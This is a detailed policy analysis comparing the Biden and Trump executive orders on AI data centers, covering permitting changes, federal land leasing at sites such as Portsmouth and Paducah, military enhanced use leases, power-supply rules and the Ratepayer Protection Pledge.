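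Biden had also told the Permitting Council, the agency that runs FAST-41, to explain the program to AI developers by July 31, 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order eight days before that date and gave the council a larger role. The council's director may publish a Qualifying Project's permit schedule on a public dashboard within 30 days of hearing about the project from an agency, and may then help the project become a "covered project" with the program's full benefits.

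Trump changed the review process more for endangered species. Federal agencies must check with wildlife officials that a project they approve won't jeopardize a protected species. Biden wanted agencies to do this quickly for each chosen site, while Trump's order has them check routine construction work once and reuse the result for ten years. Biden had planned a similar shortcut for NEPA through a general review of AI data centers.

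The most important change to the permit measures was probably that Trump extended them to private land, where most developers build. Biden had confined most of them to federal sites. Trump also told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write or change regulations under the main air, water, waste and chemical laws to speed up Qualifying Projects. Biden had asked the EPA only to advise developers and state officials on getting air permits under the existing rules. Trump's order also added an instruction to find polluted industrial land that data centers could reuse.

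Trump also loosened the terms for awarding land. Biden required open bidding for every data center site, but Trump required competition only for military leases. Under Trump's order, the Interior and Energy departments were to consult industry, then ask the Commerce Department which companies should receive sites. Trump also dropped Biden's goal of giving at least one award to a group of smaller firms.

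The July order removed several other lease terms, including the rule that tenants pay for grid upgrades, the offer of spare computing capacity to startups and the preference for American-made chips. Trump's advisers pursued some of these aims by other means. For example, they wanted startups to be able to buy computing power on spot and forward markets instead of depending on conditions in federal leases. The order removed Biden's instruction to impose lease conditions, but agencies can still set their own where their leasing laws allow it.

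### Two definitions of an AI data center

Biden and Trump also used different criteria to select projects. Under Biden's frontier test, a data center built to run finished models would have qualified only if it could also have trained a state-of-the-art one. Trump's fixed 100-megawatt threshold applies whether a data center trains models or runs them, and his $500 million test depends only on capital. A project could meet his definition and still be far from the frontier, since leading developers were expected to want sites fifty times larger than the 100-megawatt threshold by 2028.

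This difference seems to reflect different motives. Officials who held the AGI-race belief would have good reason to reserve scarce federal sites for training the most advanced models, as Biden did. Trump's definition looks more like ordinary industrial policy. He opened the order by announcing "a golden age for American manufacturing and technological dominance", and offered the makers of switches and storage equipment the same status as the builders of data centers.

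But the definitions also served different purposes. Biden needed a narrow category because he was choosing tenants for a handful of sites. Trump was deciding which projects should get faster permits, and a permit official can find the megawatts on a utility application but can't easily judge whether a future model will be state of the art. Trump's threshold also covers every site that could plausibly train a frontier model. Even someone convinced of a race to AGI might have chosen it, because developers need computing power to run models for research as well as to train them.

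Biden's definition also does not establish that he held the AGI-race belief. Neither order contains the term AGI. Biden justified his order by citing logistics, cyber defense, economic competitiveness, clean energy and the need to keep frontier AI in the United States. The definitions are good evidence of what each president wanted to build, but much weaker evidence of why he wanted to build it.

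### The stated reason for the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order in one sentence and gave no reason there. In the fact sheet, the White House explained the decision by criticizing the DEI and climate requirements in Biden's order. It did not object to leasing federal land to AI companies, and the same fact sheet listed construction on federal land among the new order's benefits.

This explanation accounts for the removal of the clean power rule, and may account for that of the labor criteria if officials counted those as DEI. It does not explain the removal of the terms on model testing, the theft of model weights or foreign investors, which the White House did not mention. Officials may have disliked those terms too, or found it easier to replace a long order than to edit it.

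The two administrations also disagreed about whether clean power was a burden. Trump's officials saw the clean power rule as an obstacle to winning the competition with other countries, while Biden's White House had presented clean power as part of that competition. Its *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) said the policy would help "position America to lead the world in clean energy deployment".

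### New categorical exclusions

Agencies had produced several new exclusions by late 2026, but most are hard to attribute to the July order. The Interior Department had already adopted 15 exclusions from other agencies on June 27, 2025, almost four weeks before Trump signed the order, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Adopts Categorical Exclusions under NEPA Section 109*. Nine came from the Forest Service and four from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company.

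On February 2, 2026, the Energy Department added a categorical exclusion that exempts advanced nuclear reactors from detailed NEPA review. It covers siting, construction, operation and dismantling, according to the department's *Notice of New Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2026). The exclusion could help data center developers that want reactors, but Nuclear News' *DOE announces NEPA exclusion for advanced reactors* (2026) traces it to one of four nuclear orders Trump signed in May 2025, before the July order.

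The department could add such exclusions quickly because in July 2025 it had moved most of its NEPA procedures from the Code of Federal Regulations into guidance, as the National Law Review explains. It no longer had to amend a regulation each time. On June 16, 2026, it adopted two exclusions from the Department of Agriculture (*DOE Adoption of Department of Agriculture CXs*, 2026). Four weeks later it adopted a Coast Guard exclusion for new construction that meets certain conditions (*DOE Adoption of U.S. Coast Guard CX L14*, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) gave plants that make or recycle electric vehicle batteries as examples of where the Coast Guard exclusion could apply.

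None of these exclusions was written for data centers, though a builder might be able to use some of them. They are part of a broader cutback in NEPA requirements under Trump. In February 2026, the Interior Department rescinded more than 80 percent of its NEPA regulations, including the requirement to analyze cumulative effects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. A developer building on Interior land would probably gain more from that change than from any single exclusion.

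### The new nationwide permits

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers published its new nationwide permits on January 8, 2026, eleven days before Trump's deadline for the review. The Corps says it proposed them on June 18, 2025, so this process too was under way before the order. The permits took effect on March 15, 2026, and are valid for five years.

Nationwide permits can save builders a lot of time. In fiscal 2024, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers took an average of 55 days to process a notice under a nationwide permit, compared with 253 days for a standard individual permit, according to its *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026). In most cases, the builder may start if the local Corps office has not replied within 45 days of receiving a complete notice.

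The Corps added data centers by name to Nationwide Permit 39, which covers commercial and institutional developments, rather than creating a separate permit for them. The law firm Sive, Paget & Riesel reports in *Army Corps Reissues and Modifies Nationwide Permits, Adding One New Permit* that the Corps did so partly because companies had pointed to the rapid spread of data centers. In *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026), the law firm Sidley describes the overall changes as modest. Builders still have to notify the Corps in advance and may destroy no more than half an acre of protected wetlands or streams.

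Trump's advisers had wanted a data center permit with neither restriction. The half-acre limit applies to the area of wetlands and other waters lost, not the size of the site, so a 600-acre campus can qualify if its designers avoid nearly all the wetlands. If the site is too wet for that, the company needs an individual permit.

Environmental groups' main worries about the action plan included the removal of advance notice, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump's AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules*. The 2026 permits did not remove it. In *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*, the NRDC, an environmental group, still accused the Corps of opening "a new shortcut for data centers". This seems overstated, because a data center could probably already have qualified as a commercial development. Naming data centers removes doubt about whether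 the permit applies, which is of some use to a builder's lawyers, but the limit on damage is the same.

The Corps may go further. In its March 2026 *Notice of Solicitation of Input on Potential Future Changes to Nationwide Permits*, it asked the public how to make the program more efficient and said it would consider the answers in future rules.

### Data centers in FAST-41

The July order had its clearest effect through FAST-41. Covered projects get coordinated permits and a public schedule. Opponents also have only two years to sue over the permits, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Data Centers and Permitting Reform* (2025). The Permitting Council says such projects reach a decision nearly 18 months faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026). That figure may overstate the program's effect, since sponsors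 choose whether to apply.

Mining accounted for most of the program's growth shortly before data centers joined. In fiscal 2025, which ended two months after Trump signed the order, 42 of the 62 new projects and 43 of the 85 active ones were in mining, according to the Permitting Council's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* (2026) reports that the council's director, Emily Domenech, said in February 2026 that it was preparing to work with a geothermal data center project in California.

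The first data center joined on April 2, 2026, more than eight months after the order. The company QTS wanted to add two buildings to the four it already had on a campus near Richmond, Virginia. The Permitting Council (2026) linked the listing to Trump's order. QTS expected to start construction by January 2028. Biden had wanted the data centers on his federal sites to be running at full capacity by then.

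The second announcement, on June 16, was for a far larger project: a 10-gigawatt campus with new gas plants that the developer SB Energy plans to build in Pike County, Ohio, partly on a former Energy Department uranium site. In *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026), the Permitting Council described the project as a "frontier training AI data center". Trump had dropped Biden's frontier test, but his administration was still speeding up permits for the kind of data center that Biden had wanted on federal land.

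The Army Corps leads federal permitting for both projects. FAST-41 does not bind the utilities and state regulators who decide when most data centers get power.

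## Federal land from candidate lists to leases

The Department of Energy began its search for tenants in April 2025 with its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025). The department named 16 sites and asked companies which ones interested them, what they would build there, how much power they would need and how long a lease they would want. It hoped construction would begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. Biden had set almost the same dates in the January 2025 order, which was still in force, except that he wanted the data centers at full capacity by the end of 2027 rather than just starting to operate.

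The department tied the request to Trump's January 2025 order on AI dominance and did not mention Biden's order. The accompanying press release, the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country for Data Center* (2025), cites only that Trump order and his main energy order. But for examples of possible lease terms, the department pointed companies to Cleanup to Clean Energy, a Biden program begun in 2023 to put clean power plants on department land.

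Many of the department's questions also covered subjects in Biden's order. It asked about spare capacity in existing grid connections, carbon capture at fossil fuel plants, computing time for researchers, and which data center components American factories could supply. It warned that tenants might have to pay for the transmission upgrades they required. But companies could skip any question, and the department proposed no hourly matching, no testing agreement with AISI and no rules for protecting model weights.

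The list consisted of 11 national laboratories, two former uranium enrichment plants and three other sites in the nuclear weapons complex. Seven of the 16 are Superfund sites, contaminated badly enough to be on the federal government's priority list for cleanup, according to Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center*. But enriching uranium and running laboratories take a lot of electricity, so many of the sites already have heavy transmission lines, which most farmland lacks. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* reports that officials also expect faster permits there.

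### Four sites and their competitions

On July 24, 2025, the day after Trump signed his July order, the Department of Energy chose four of the sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and Savannah River, a nuclear weapons site in South Carolina. It now cited that order as one of its reasons. The department still had no tenants for the sites, and each site's managers had to run their own competition to choose them.

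Mondaq's *Department of Energy solicits proposals for AI data centers and co-located power* gives the solicitation dates for three of the sites. Idaho accepted applications from September 9 to November 7, and Oak Ridge and Savannah River accepted them from September 30 to the first week of December. Paducah, the last site to open, asked for offers on November 4 and gave companies until January 30, 2026, according to Energy Department slides published by the National Academies.

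Companies therefore had between 59 and 87 days to prepare a bid, about two to three times the 30 days Biden had allowed. The extra time was sensible for projects of this size. But when the last bids arrived, the department's target date for starting construction had passed, and it had not yet chosen a developer for any of the four sites.

### What the department offered at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offered about 245 acres for lease at two sites in Oak Ridge. About 95 acres beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory were for data centers only. Up to 150 acres were on the former site of K-25, a uranium enrichment plant built for the Manhattan Project, where a company could build data centers, power plants or both.

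The department would lease the land as it stood. The tenant would clear and grade it, arrange its own electricity and water, and pay for any improvements to existing infrastructure that these required. When the lease ended, the tenant would have to remove its buildings and restore the land, unless the department chose to keep the buildings without paying for them. The tenant would also need the department's approval to sublet. Biden's cost term had covered much of this, and the department was asking for it even though Trump had dropped that term from his order two months earlier. The department also planned to examine bidders' foreign connections.

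The land beside the laboratory lies within the city of Oak Ridge, but local zoning rules do not apply to federal property there. The department still promised to coordinate with local governments. Where residents oppose data centers, the zoning exemption could matter more to a developer than the price of the land.

The K-25 land was much harder to build on. More than half of the 150 acres lay within the footprint of the demolished plant. That footprint is now part of a national historical park, and a preservation agreement limits its use to commemoration. A developer would have had to persuade the parties to amend that agreement. The department also presumed that any new building would have to convey the scale of the old mile-long one. The tenant could not use the groundwater and would need the department's approval to dig.

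Companies submitted proposals by the deadline anyway, but the department was turning them down for now, according to Ben Williams, a spokesman for its cleanup office at Oak Ridge. He told Hellbender Press, an environmental journal in southern Appalachia, that the department wanted to concentrate on completing leases at two other former enrichment sites, Portsmouth in Ohio and Paducah. If that is the real reason, the department had interested companies but lacked the capacity to negotiate leases with them. Weak proposals could also explain the decision.

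### Idaho and Savannah River

Idaho was the first site for which the department invited bids, but more than a year after the call closed, the department does not appear to have announced a developer there. In its April 2025 request, the department had singled Idaho out for the studies and permit work already done for new nuclear reactors. That work is attractive to a company planning for the 2030s, but it would have done little to get a data center running by 2027.

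At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, ran the competition. In July 2026 the department chose Amentum, an engineering contractor that does much of its work for the government, and DC Blox, a data center developer. Fierce Network describes their plan as a one-gigawatt campus with two gigawatts of on-site gas and nuclear generation. Late in 2026, Amentum was still negotiating the lease. While talks continue, the companies have only the right to negotiate for the land, and any opening date is provisional.

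### Paducah

The department offered up to 700 acres at Paducah for AI data centers and advanced nuclear power, to be developed in three phases. It chose its partners 180 days after the bidding closed, whereas Biden had allowed about two months. Brookfield, an investment company, will develop and operate the campus. The power company NextEra Energy will build and own the energy infrastructure, which will consist of gas plants and batteries rather than reactors.

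The campus is to draw 1.8 gigawatts, as much as Savannah River's planned one gigawatt and the first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth combined. The Department of Energy put the private investment at more than $100 billion. The department described the arrangement as a partnership and did not mention a signed lease. Kentucky's Public Service Commission still had to approve local utilities' agreement to supply the campus.

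The department expects construction to end in 2031. Developers usually build campuses of this size in phases, so parts of it could open earlier, but the department gave no date for a first phase. The site was supposed to help meet a 2027 target, and its developer was chosen only 17 months before that target expires.

### Portsmouth

Portsmouth has progressed furthest, although it was not one of the four sites. It lies near Piketon in southern Ohio, where a federal plant enriched uranium for decades. The Department of Energy proposed in November 2025 to lease 189 acres there, according to its *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2025). One of the laws it relied on was the Hall Amendment, which covers land the department no longer needs at sites it is closing or reorganizing. That law lets the department charge less than market rent and accept payment in kind, whereas Biden had wanted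 tenants on federal sites to pay fair market value.

The tenant is a subsidiary of SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Baxtel's data center directory entry, *SB Energy*, dates the lease to February 2026. That month the Trump administration announced the project as part of a trade deal with Japan. On March 20, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick broke ground with the company. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) says that the project will begin on the 189 acres and that SB Energy will help fund the site's cleanup.

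The ceremony came well before the company was ready to build. Almost six weeks later, the Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026) described the first phase of the lease as a period for the tenant to assess whether the campus was feasible and what permits and design it needed. The lease also requires the tenant to carry out an environmental assessment of the land, a reasonable precaution at a former uranium plant.

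The department exempted both steps from detailed NEPA review, the lease under a categorical exclusion for property transfers and the assessment under one for site studies. Both exclusions cover general categories of routine actions, so the department did not need one written for data centers. Agencies may not split a project into pieces too small to require a full review. An opponent might object that the department did this with a very large project, but its compliance officer certified in both cases that it had not.

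### How much of the campus is on federal land

Officials presented Portsmouth as the model for building on federal land, but much of the campus may stand on private land next door. SB Energy had announced a 10-gigawatt complex on the federal site, then applied for a state permit to build one of the same size on farmland. In June 2026, David Forster of the public broadcaster WOUB asked why, and the company replied that it was planning a single complex across both sites and had not decided how to divide it (Forster, 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*).

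SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* also describes a complex on private land. It would occupy about 2,700 acres beside the federal site, and the company was not asking the Energy Department for any permitting help. The 189 leased acres would be about 7 percent of the combined area. The department called them "Batch 1", so it may intend to lease more.

One reason for the split may be that the government doesn't have enough clean land ready. Its cleanup of the plant will probably continue into the 2030s, and Forster could not establish how much of the site was fit to build on. The farmland also has access to the location's most valuable feature, its grid connection. SB Energy told investors that nearby transmission lines had capacity available partly because the enrichment plant had closed, according to a passage quoted in *Route 23, Ohio*, an investment newsletter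 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

SB Energy would pay no property tax on land owned by the Energy Department, but it may not need federal land to avoid that tax. In terms published for comment in November, Pike County (2026) proposed to exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would make fixed payments totaling $1.5 billion if it built all 17 planned buildings. It would pay $120 million of that by September 2029 whether or not any building was running, and the rest would come to about $5.4 million a year for each building in operation. The company would make these payments on any of its buildings, so a building's location would matter less for tax.

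The government supplied a first plot, political support and a link to the trade deal, and these may have been decisive in bringing SB Energy to Pike County. But once there, the company sought much of its space on ordinary farmland, which complicates the case for federal land.

### OpenAI's lease

The campus had no committed user until August 17, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease about eight gigawatts of its capacity for 20 years. The Energy Department leases the federal land to SB Energy, which will build, own and operate the data centers and lease them to OpenAI. Biden's order had already allowed a property developer to own a data center that an AI company uses.

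The eight gigawatts are the power available to the computers. The full campus will draw about ten gigawatts, because cooling and other equipment also need electricity. Baxtel counts 17 leases, one for each building. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest in stages through 2032. It wants the capacity for training frontier models and serving customers. Biden's frontier test would very probably have covered the project.

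OpenAI will start paying rent only when finished capacity becomes available, so SB Energy has to borrow heavily long before then. Lenders have to consider what happens if OpenAI cannot pay in, say, 2035 for buildings designed around its needs. The chipmaker Nvidia has taken on part of that risk by investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing part of the value of the leases on the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to extend its support to most of the rest.

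According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or fails to pay its rent, the owners first try to find another tenant or sell the buildings. Nvidia then generally pays the difference between what they recover and a guaranteed minimum, up to a total of $105 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, but that promise is worth least if OpenAI goes bankrupt, which is the outcome lenders fear most. Nvidia has a commercial reason to take the risk because it also becomes the only supplier of AI computing equipment on the campus.

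The lease makes the project much more credible, because eight gigawatts of data centers without a customer would have been very hard to finance. But it does not guarantee that SB Energy will build them. OpenAI made development conditional on permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing. Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI can also terminate leases if SB Energy misses certain milestones, and that SB Energy can terminate them if it does not receive the promised credit support on time.

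### Permits and construction at Portsmouth

SB Energy needs permission from the Army Corps of Engineers and the state of Ohio to disturb streams and wetlands on the private land. The Permitting Council had announced the FAST-41 listing as the redevelopment of an Energy Department site combined with nearby private land. But the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) describes the project as two buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land. So far, the program has most clearly helped the campus on private land, and Biden's order probably would not have provided that help because it focused on federal sites.

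Two of the four reviews on that dashboard were complete by late 2026, and the other two were due by January 29, 2027. The original target was late December, but the council's director granted an extension on September 28, after SB Energy changed the project area to avoid a cultural site. Ohio's environmental agency had also sent back a water-quality filing that summer for lacking information on wetlands, endangered species and alternatives.

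By November the company had cut the private land in its state application from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500 (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). It gave several reasons, including wanting to keep the buildings together. It still planned ten gigawatts and said the application did not cover the whole campus. The reduction therefore does not show that the project shrank, but it makes the final layout even less clear than it was in June.

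Federal officials kept promoting the campus while the company dealt with these details. Steffen (2026) reported in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* that Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh, who runs the department's cleanup program, stopped in Cincinnati in October to publicize the campus. Satellite images taken between October 27 and November 10 show cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SB Energy told Forster that it was starting to grade a limited area where it already had permits and would begin building the first 800 megawatts before the end of the year.

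### Land on military bases

The armed services lease land under a different law, section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code. It lets the secretary of a military department rent out land that the department wants to keep, if the lease would promote national defense or serve the public interest. Officials call the larger and longer deals enhanced use leases. The developer finances and owns what it builds, and the base receives at least the fair market value of the land in cash or in kind.

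Payment in kind makes these leases interesting for data centers. If the fair rent for a plot is $10 million a year, the developer could pay it all in cash, or pay $4 million and use the other $6 million to build and maintain a power system that keeps the base running when the public grid fails. A large data center needs substations and backup power anyway, so extending them to the base may cost the developer less than the base would spend on its own system.

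A developer could similarly pay in computing, by reserving part of the data center for military use. The law lists utility services and new facilities among the permitted forms of payment, and also allows other services connected with activity on the leased land, which could include computing. This appeals to the base because it gets equipment or services without waiting for Congress to appropriate money. But computing is difficult to value over a decades-long lease. The price of a given amount falls quickly, so a contract that promised a fixed quantity would give the military less value each year. The contract would have to promise regularly updated equipment or a share of the data center's capacity instead.

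The Air Force acted first. It inquired about Davis-Monthan in Arizona in March 2025, and in October it offered land on that base and four others: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey.

The Army overtook the Air Force in naming companies. In March 2026 it chose the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. A chosen company normally still has to negotiate the lease, including how much of the rent it will pay in kind, before it can build. In November 2026 the Army offered land on nine bases. It evidently thought the first round was worth repeating, although no data center from that round could have been finished yet.

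Military bases share some strengths with Energy Department sites, such as guarded land and a single owner, but the military is still using them. A data center must not interfere with flying, radar or weapons testing. The military also has to plan for the chance that it will need the land back before a lease of several decades ends, a risk that is much smaller at a closed uranium plant.

### Public land in the West

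Biden had asked the Interior Department only to find land for power plants, but under Trump it also looks for data center sites. The Washington Sun covered the search by the department's Bureau of Land Management in *Inside Trump's Aggressive Push to Build Data Centers on Public Lands* (September 2026).

The Bureau of Land Management has by far the most land to offer, about 245 million acres, nearly all of it in the western states. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 allows it to lease land to a company, grant a right-of-way for a power line or pipeline, or sell a parcel if its land-use plan for the area permits. After a sale, the government could no longer set conditions as a landlord.

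Most of the bureau's land has never had a large industrial user, so it lacks the strong grid connection that made Portsmouth attractive. Much of it is also short of water. Biden's criterion for power plant sites, a nearby transmission line with at least a gigawatt of spare capacity, makes sense for data centers too, but it excludes a great deal of the land. The bureau's total acreage is therefore a poor guide to how much computing capacity its land could support soon.

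### The record against the 2027 target

The Energy Department is very unlikely to have a working AI data center from this program by the end of 2027, because the first capacity at Portsmouth, its most advanced project, is due in 2028. The military projects will probably not be finished by the end of 2027 either. If construction takes the usual two years, even a company that started work at Fort Bliss on the day the Army chose it would finish in March 2028.

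Choosing tenants has caused most of the delay. The Department of Energy took almost 16 months after its April 2025 request for information to choose a developer for Paducah. Environmental permits have caused much less delay so far. The only documented delay in the federal schedule at Portsmouth is about a month, and it concerns private land. Construction at Portsmouth is expected to last until 2032, mainly because the later phases depend on new power plants and transmission lines.

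Biden's schedule, which would also have been hard to meet, called for the Energy Department to find at least three sites and choose their developers by June 30, 2025. The department had developers for three sites by July 2026, about 13 months later, so Trump's officials roughly matched the number of sites Biden had asked for. The Portsmouth campus may greatly exceed what Biden had in mind, since it would be twice as large as the five-gigawatt training sites his staff expected leading developers to want.

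The table is current as of early December 2026. The target applied to the start of operation, so part of a campus with a 2031 completion date could still open earlier.

| Site | Developer | Size | Status | Expected date | Against the 2027 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 10 gigawatts, about 8 of them for computers | 189 federal acres leased; grading starting; permits pending for private land | First 800 megawatts in 2028, the rest through 2032 | Missed by up to a year for the first phase |
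| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 gigawatts | Developers chosen; state approval of power supply pending | Completion in 2031 | Full campus about four years late |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum and DC Blox | 1 gigawatt | Developers chosen; lease under negotiation | Depends on the lease | Very unlikely to meet it |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | About 245 acres offered | Proposals turned down for now | None | Will not meet it |
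| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | No project announced | Applications closed in November 2025 | None | Very unlikely to meet it |

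## Power supply and who pays for it

Campuses as large as Portsmouth need new power plants and lines, so a policy for AI data centers has to settle what fuels those plants may use, who pays for them, and how the data centers connect to the grid. Biden and Trump took nearly opposite positions on fuel but similar ones on who pays. Trump's Energy Department pushed regulators harder on grid connections than Biden had planned to.

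### Hourly matching with new clean power

Many companies that advertise clean power buy enough of it to match their total electricity use over a year, regardless of when it is generated. Biden's hourly matching rule was stricter, requiring tenants on federal sites to have enough new clean power to cover their use in every hour.

A data center that draws a steady gigawatt uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. Solar panels in a sunny place produce about 25 percent of their capacity on average, counting the nights, so one gigawatt of panels yields about 6 gigawatt-hours a day. The data center therefore needs about 4 gigawatts of panels. With annual matching, the company would not need any more than that.

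Hourly matching also requires the company to supply power at night. If the panels carry the full load for ten hours, batteries must supply the other 14 gigawatt-hours. Batteries lose roughly 15 percent of the energy that passes through them, so the company needs about 4.4 gigawatts of panels to cover an average day. A cloudy winter week would drain the batteries on the first night, so a developer would probably add wind, geothermal or nuclear power instead of buying enough panels and batteries for the worst week.

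Biden demanded new plants to limit emissions and also, according to the text in the Federal Register, to keep data centers from leaving the grid short of supply. He required the new plants to have "capacity value", the credit a plant earns for output that grid operators can count on when supply is tight. Trump's officials nevertheless treated the rule as a climate measure.

### What Trump's order favored instead

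Trump dropped the matching rule and replaced it with a preference for baseload plants, which run around the clock. His July 2025 order in the Federal Register offers faster permits and federal aid for components that include equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, along with "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources".

The list includes gas turbines but not solar panels or wind turbines, though Trump did not forbid solar or wind power. A data center can buy solar power and still be a Qualifying Project. A solar developer could even argue that its project is "energy infrastructure", since Trump gave examples of that category without limiting it to them.

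Biden's rule would have bound every tenant on a federal site. Trump's list affects which suppliers get help, and he set no condition on the power a data center uses.

### Paducah under the two rules

NextEra's plan for Paducah shows the effect of this change. The Department of Energy expects 2 gigawatts of new gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries to support a campus that draws 1.8 gigawatts. The July 2025 order allows this mix, but under the January 2025 order the gas would have counted as clean only if the plants captured at least 90 percent of their annual carbon dioxide emissions and stored them permanently. The department did not mention carbon capture when it announced the project.

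The batteries would not have made the plan clean enough to meet the order, because they would have been no cleaner than the power that charged them. An Energy Secretary could perhaps still have approved the plan under the order's national security exception.

An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If the campus ran at full load all year, it would use 15.8 million megawatt-hours. Generating all of that from gas would emit about 6 million tonnes, as much as 1.4 million American cars emit in a year. Capturing 90 percent would cut that to about 0.6 million tonnes.

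To meet Biden's rule with solar power, the developers would have needed at least 7.2 gigawatts of panels, plus batteries for the night. At about six acres per megawatt, the panels would have covered roughly 43,000 acres, compared with the 700 acres the department offered at Paducah. The developers could have put the panels elsewhere, as long as the power could reach the site, but finding that much land would probably have taken years.

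The department says the project's generation and storage would exceed the campus's needs, leaving electricity for the regional grid. The gas plants exceed the campus's demand by only 0.2 gigawatts, so most of the surplus would have to come from the batteries. The department gave the batteries' power but not how long they can sustain it. If they last four hours, a common design, they would hold 10.4 gigawatt-hours, enough to run the campus for just under six hours. That could help other customers on the grid substantially on a hot evening but would add very little electricity over a year.

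### Reactors on federal land

On fuel, the two administrations agree most clearly about nuclear power. Biden counted it as clean and Trump counts it as dispatchable. It suits data centers because a reactor's output is almost as steady as their demand. Both presidents also looked to Energy Department sites and military bases as places for reactors. Several of these sites have hosted nuclear work for decades.

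Biden wanted the government to choose sites and plan for reactors in advance, and the Energy Department was to consider whether to support reactors on its land financially. Trump has relied more on developers' proposals and lighter environmental review, including the 2026 exclusion for advanced reactors, though in his July 2025 order he told the Defense Secretary to find room on military bases for Covered Components, which include nuclear equipment.

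Neither approach has yet supplied a data center with nuclear power. Even at Paducah, where the department had invited nuclear proposals, the developers chose gas. Trump's rules let developers use gas until reactors are ready, whereas Biden's would have required tenants to use other clean power in the meantime.

### The principle that companies pay

Utilities normally spread the cost of new plants and lines over many customers. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for one data center and plans to recover the money over 30 years. If the data center closes after five, other customers may have to pay most of the $1 billion.

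Biden's policy was that AI companies had to finance the infrastructure they needed, and the cost term in leases for federal sites would have enforced this. He also gave the Energy Department 180 days to report on how AI data centers affect electricity prices and which rate structures would protect other customers. The department was then to help state utility commissions, which set most retail rates, design those structures.

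Trump's July 2025 order had no equivalent, although his Energy Department still made tenants at Oak Ridge pay for their own grid connections. Trump returned to the principle in his State of the Union address on February 24, 2026, when he announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, according to the EPA (2026).

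The law firm Perkins Coie counts five commitments in the pledge. In the central one, the companies agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their new demand and pay its full cost (White House, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). They also agreed to pay for the upgrades needed to deliver the power (White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states and, according to Power Magazine, agreed to pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. In the example above, the company that left after five years would still owe the utility for its lines.

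The pledge is close to what Biden wanted from tenants, in that companies must add new supply so that they don't compete with households for existing power. But Biden required the new supply to be clean and to match demand hour by hour, while the pledge allows any fuel. The administration counts among its successes a 900-megawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe is powering entirely with on-site gas and batteries, according to the White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026).

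### Whether the pledge binds anyone

In the proclamation that accompanied the signing (Federal Register, 2026), Trump wrote that the companies "guarantee" their data centers will not raise household electricity costs. The pledge cannot guarantee this. Perkins Coie calls the pledge purely voluntary, and the Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises officials on energy policy, notes that it does not directly change state or federal policy.

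State officials have much more power over electricity supply and rates than the president does. *State utility laws are the primary barrier*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that states should let business customers choose their own power suppliers so that technology companies can buy new supply more easily. In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) think that the pledge and new state rates together form a workable framework, but it depends on legislatures, utility commissions and governors to enforce it.

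Trump tried to recruit some of those officials on July 23, 2026. According to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*, 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 governors joined his ratepayer pledge. Adding utilities was sensible, because they are the other party to any contract over rates. But all the governors were Republicans, so the group did not include the Democratic governor of Virginia, the state with the most data centers.

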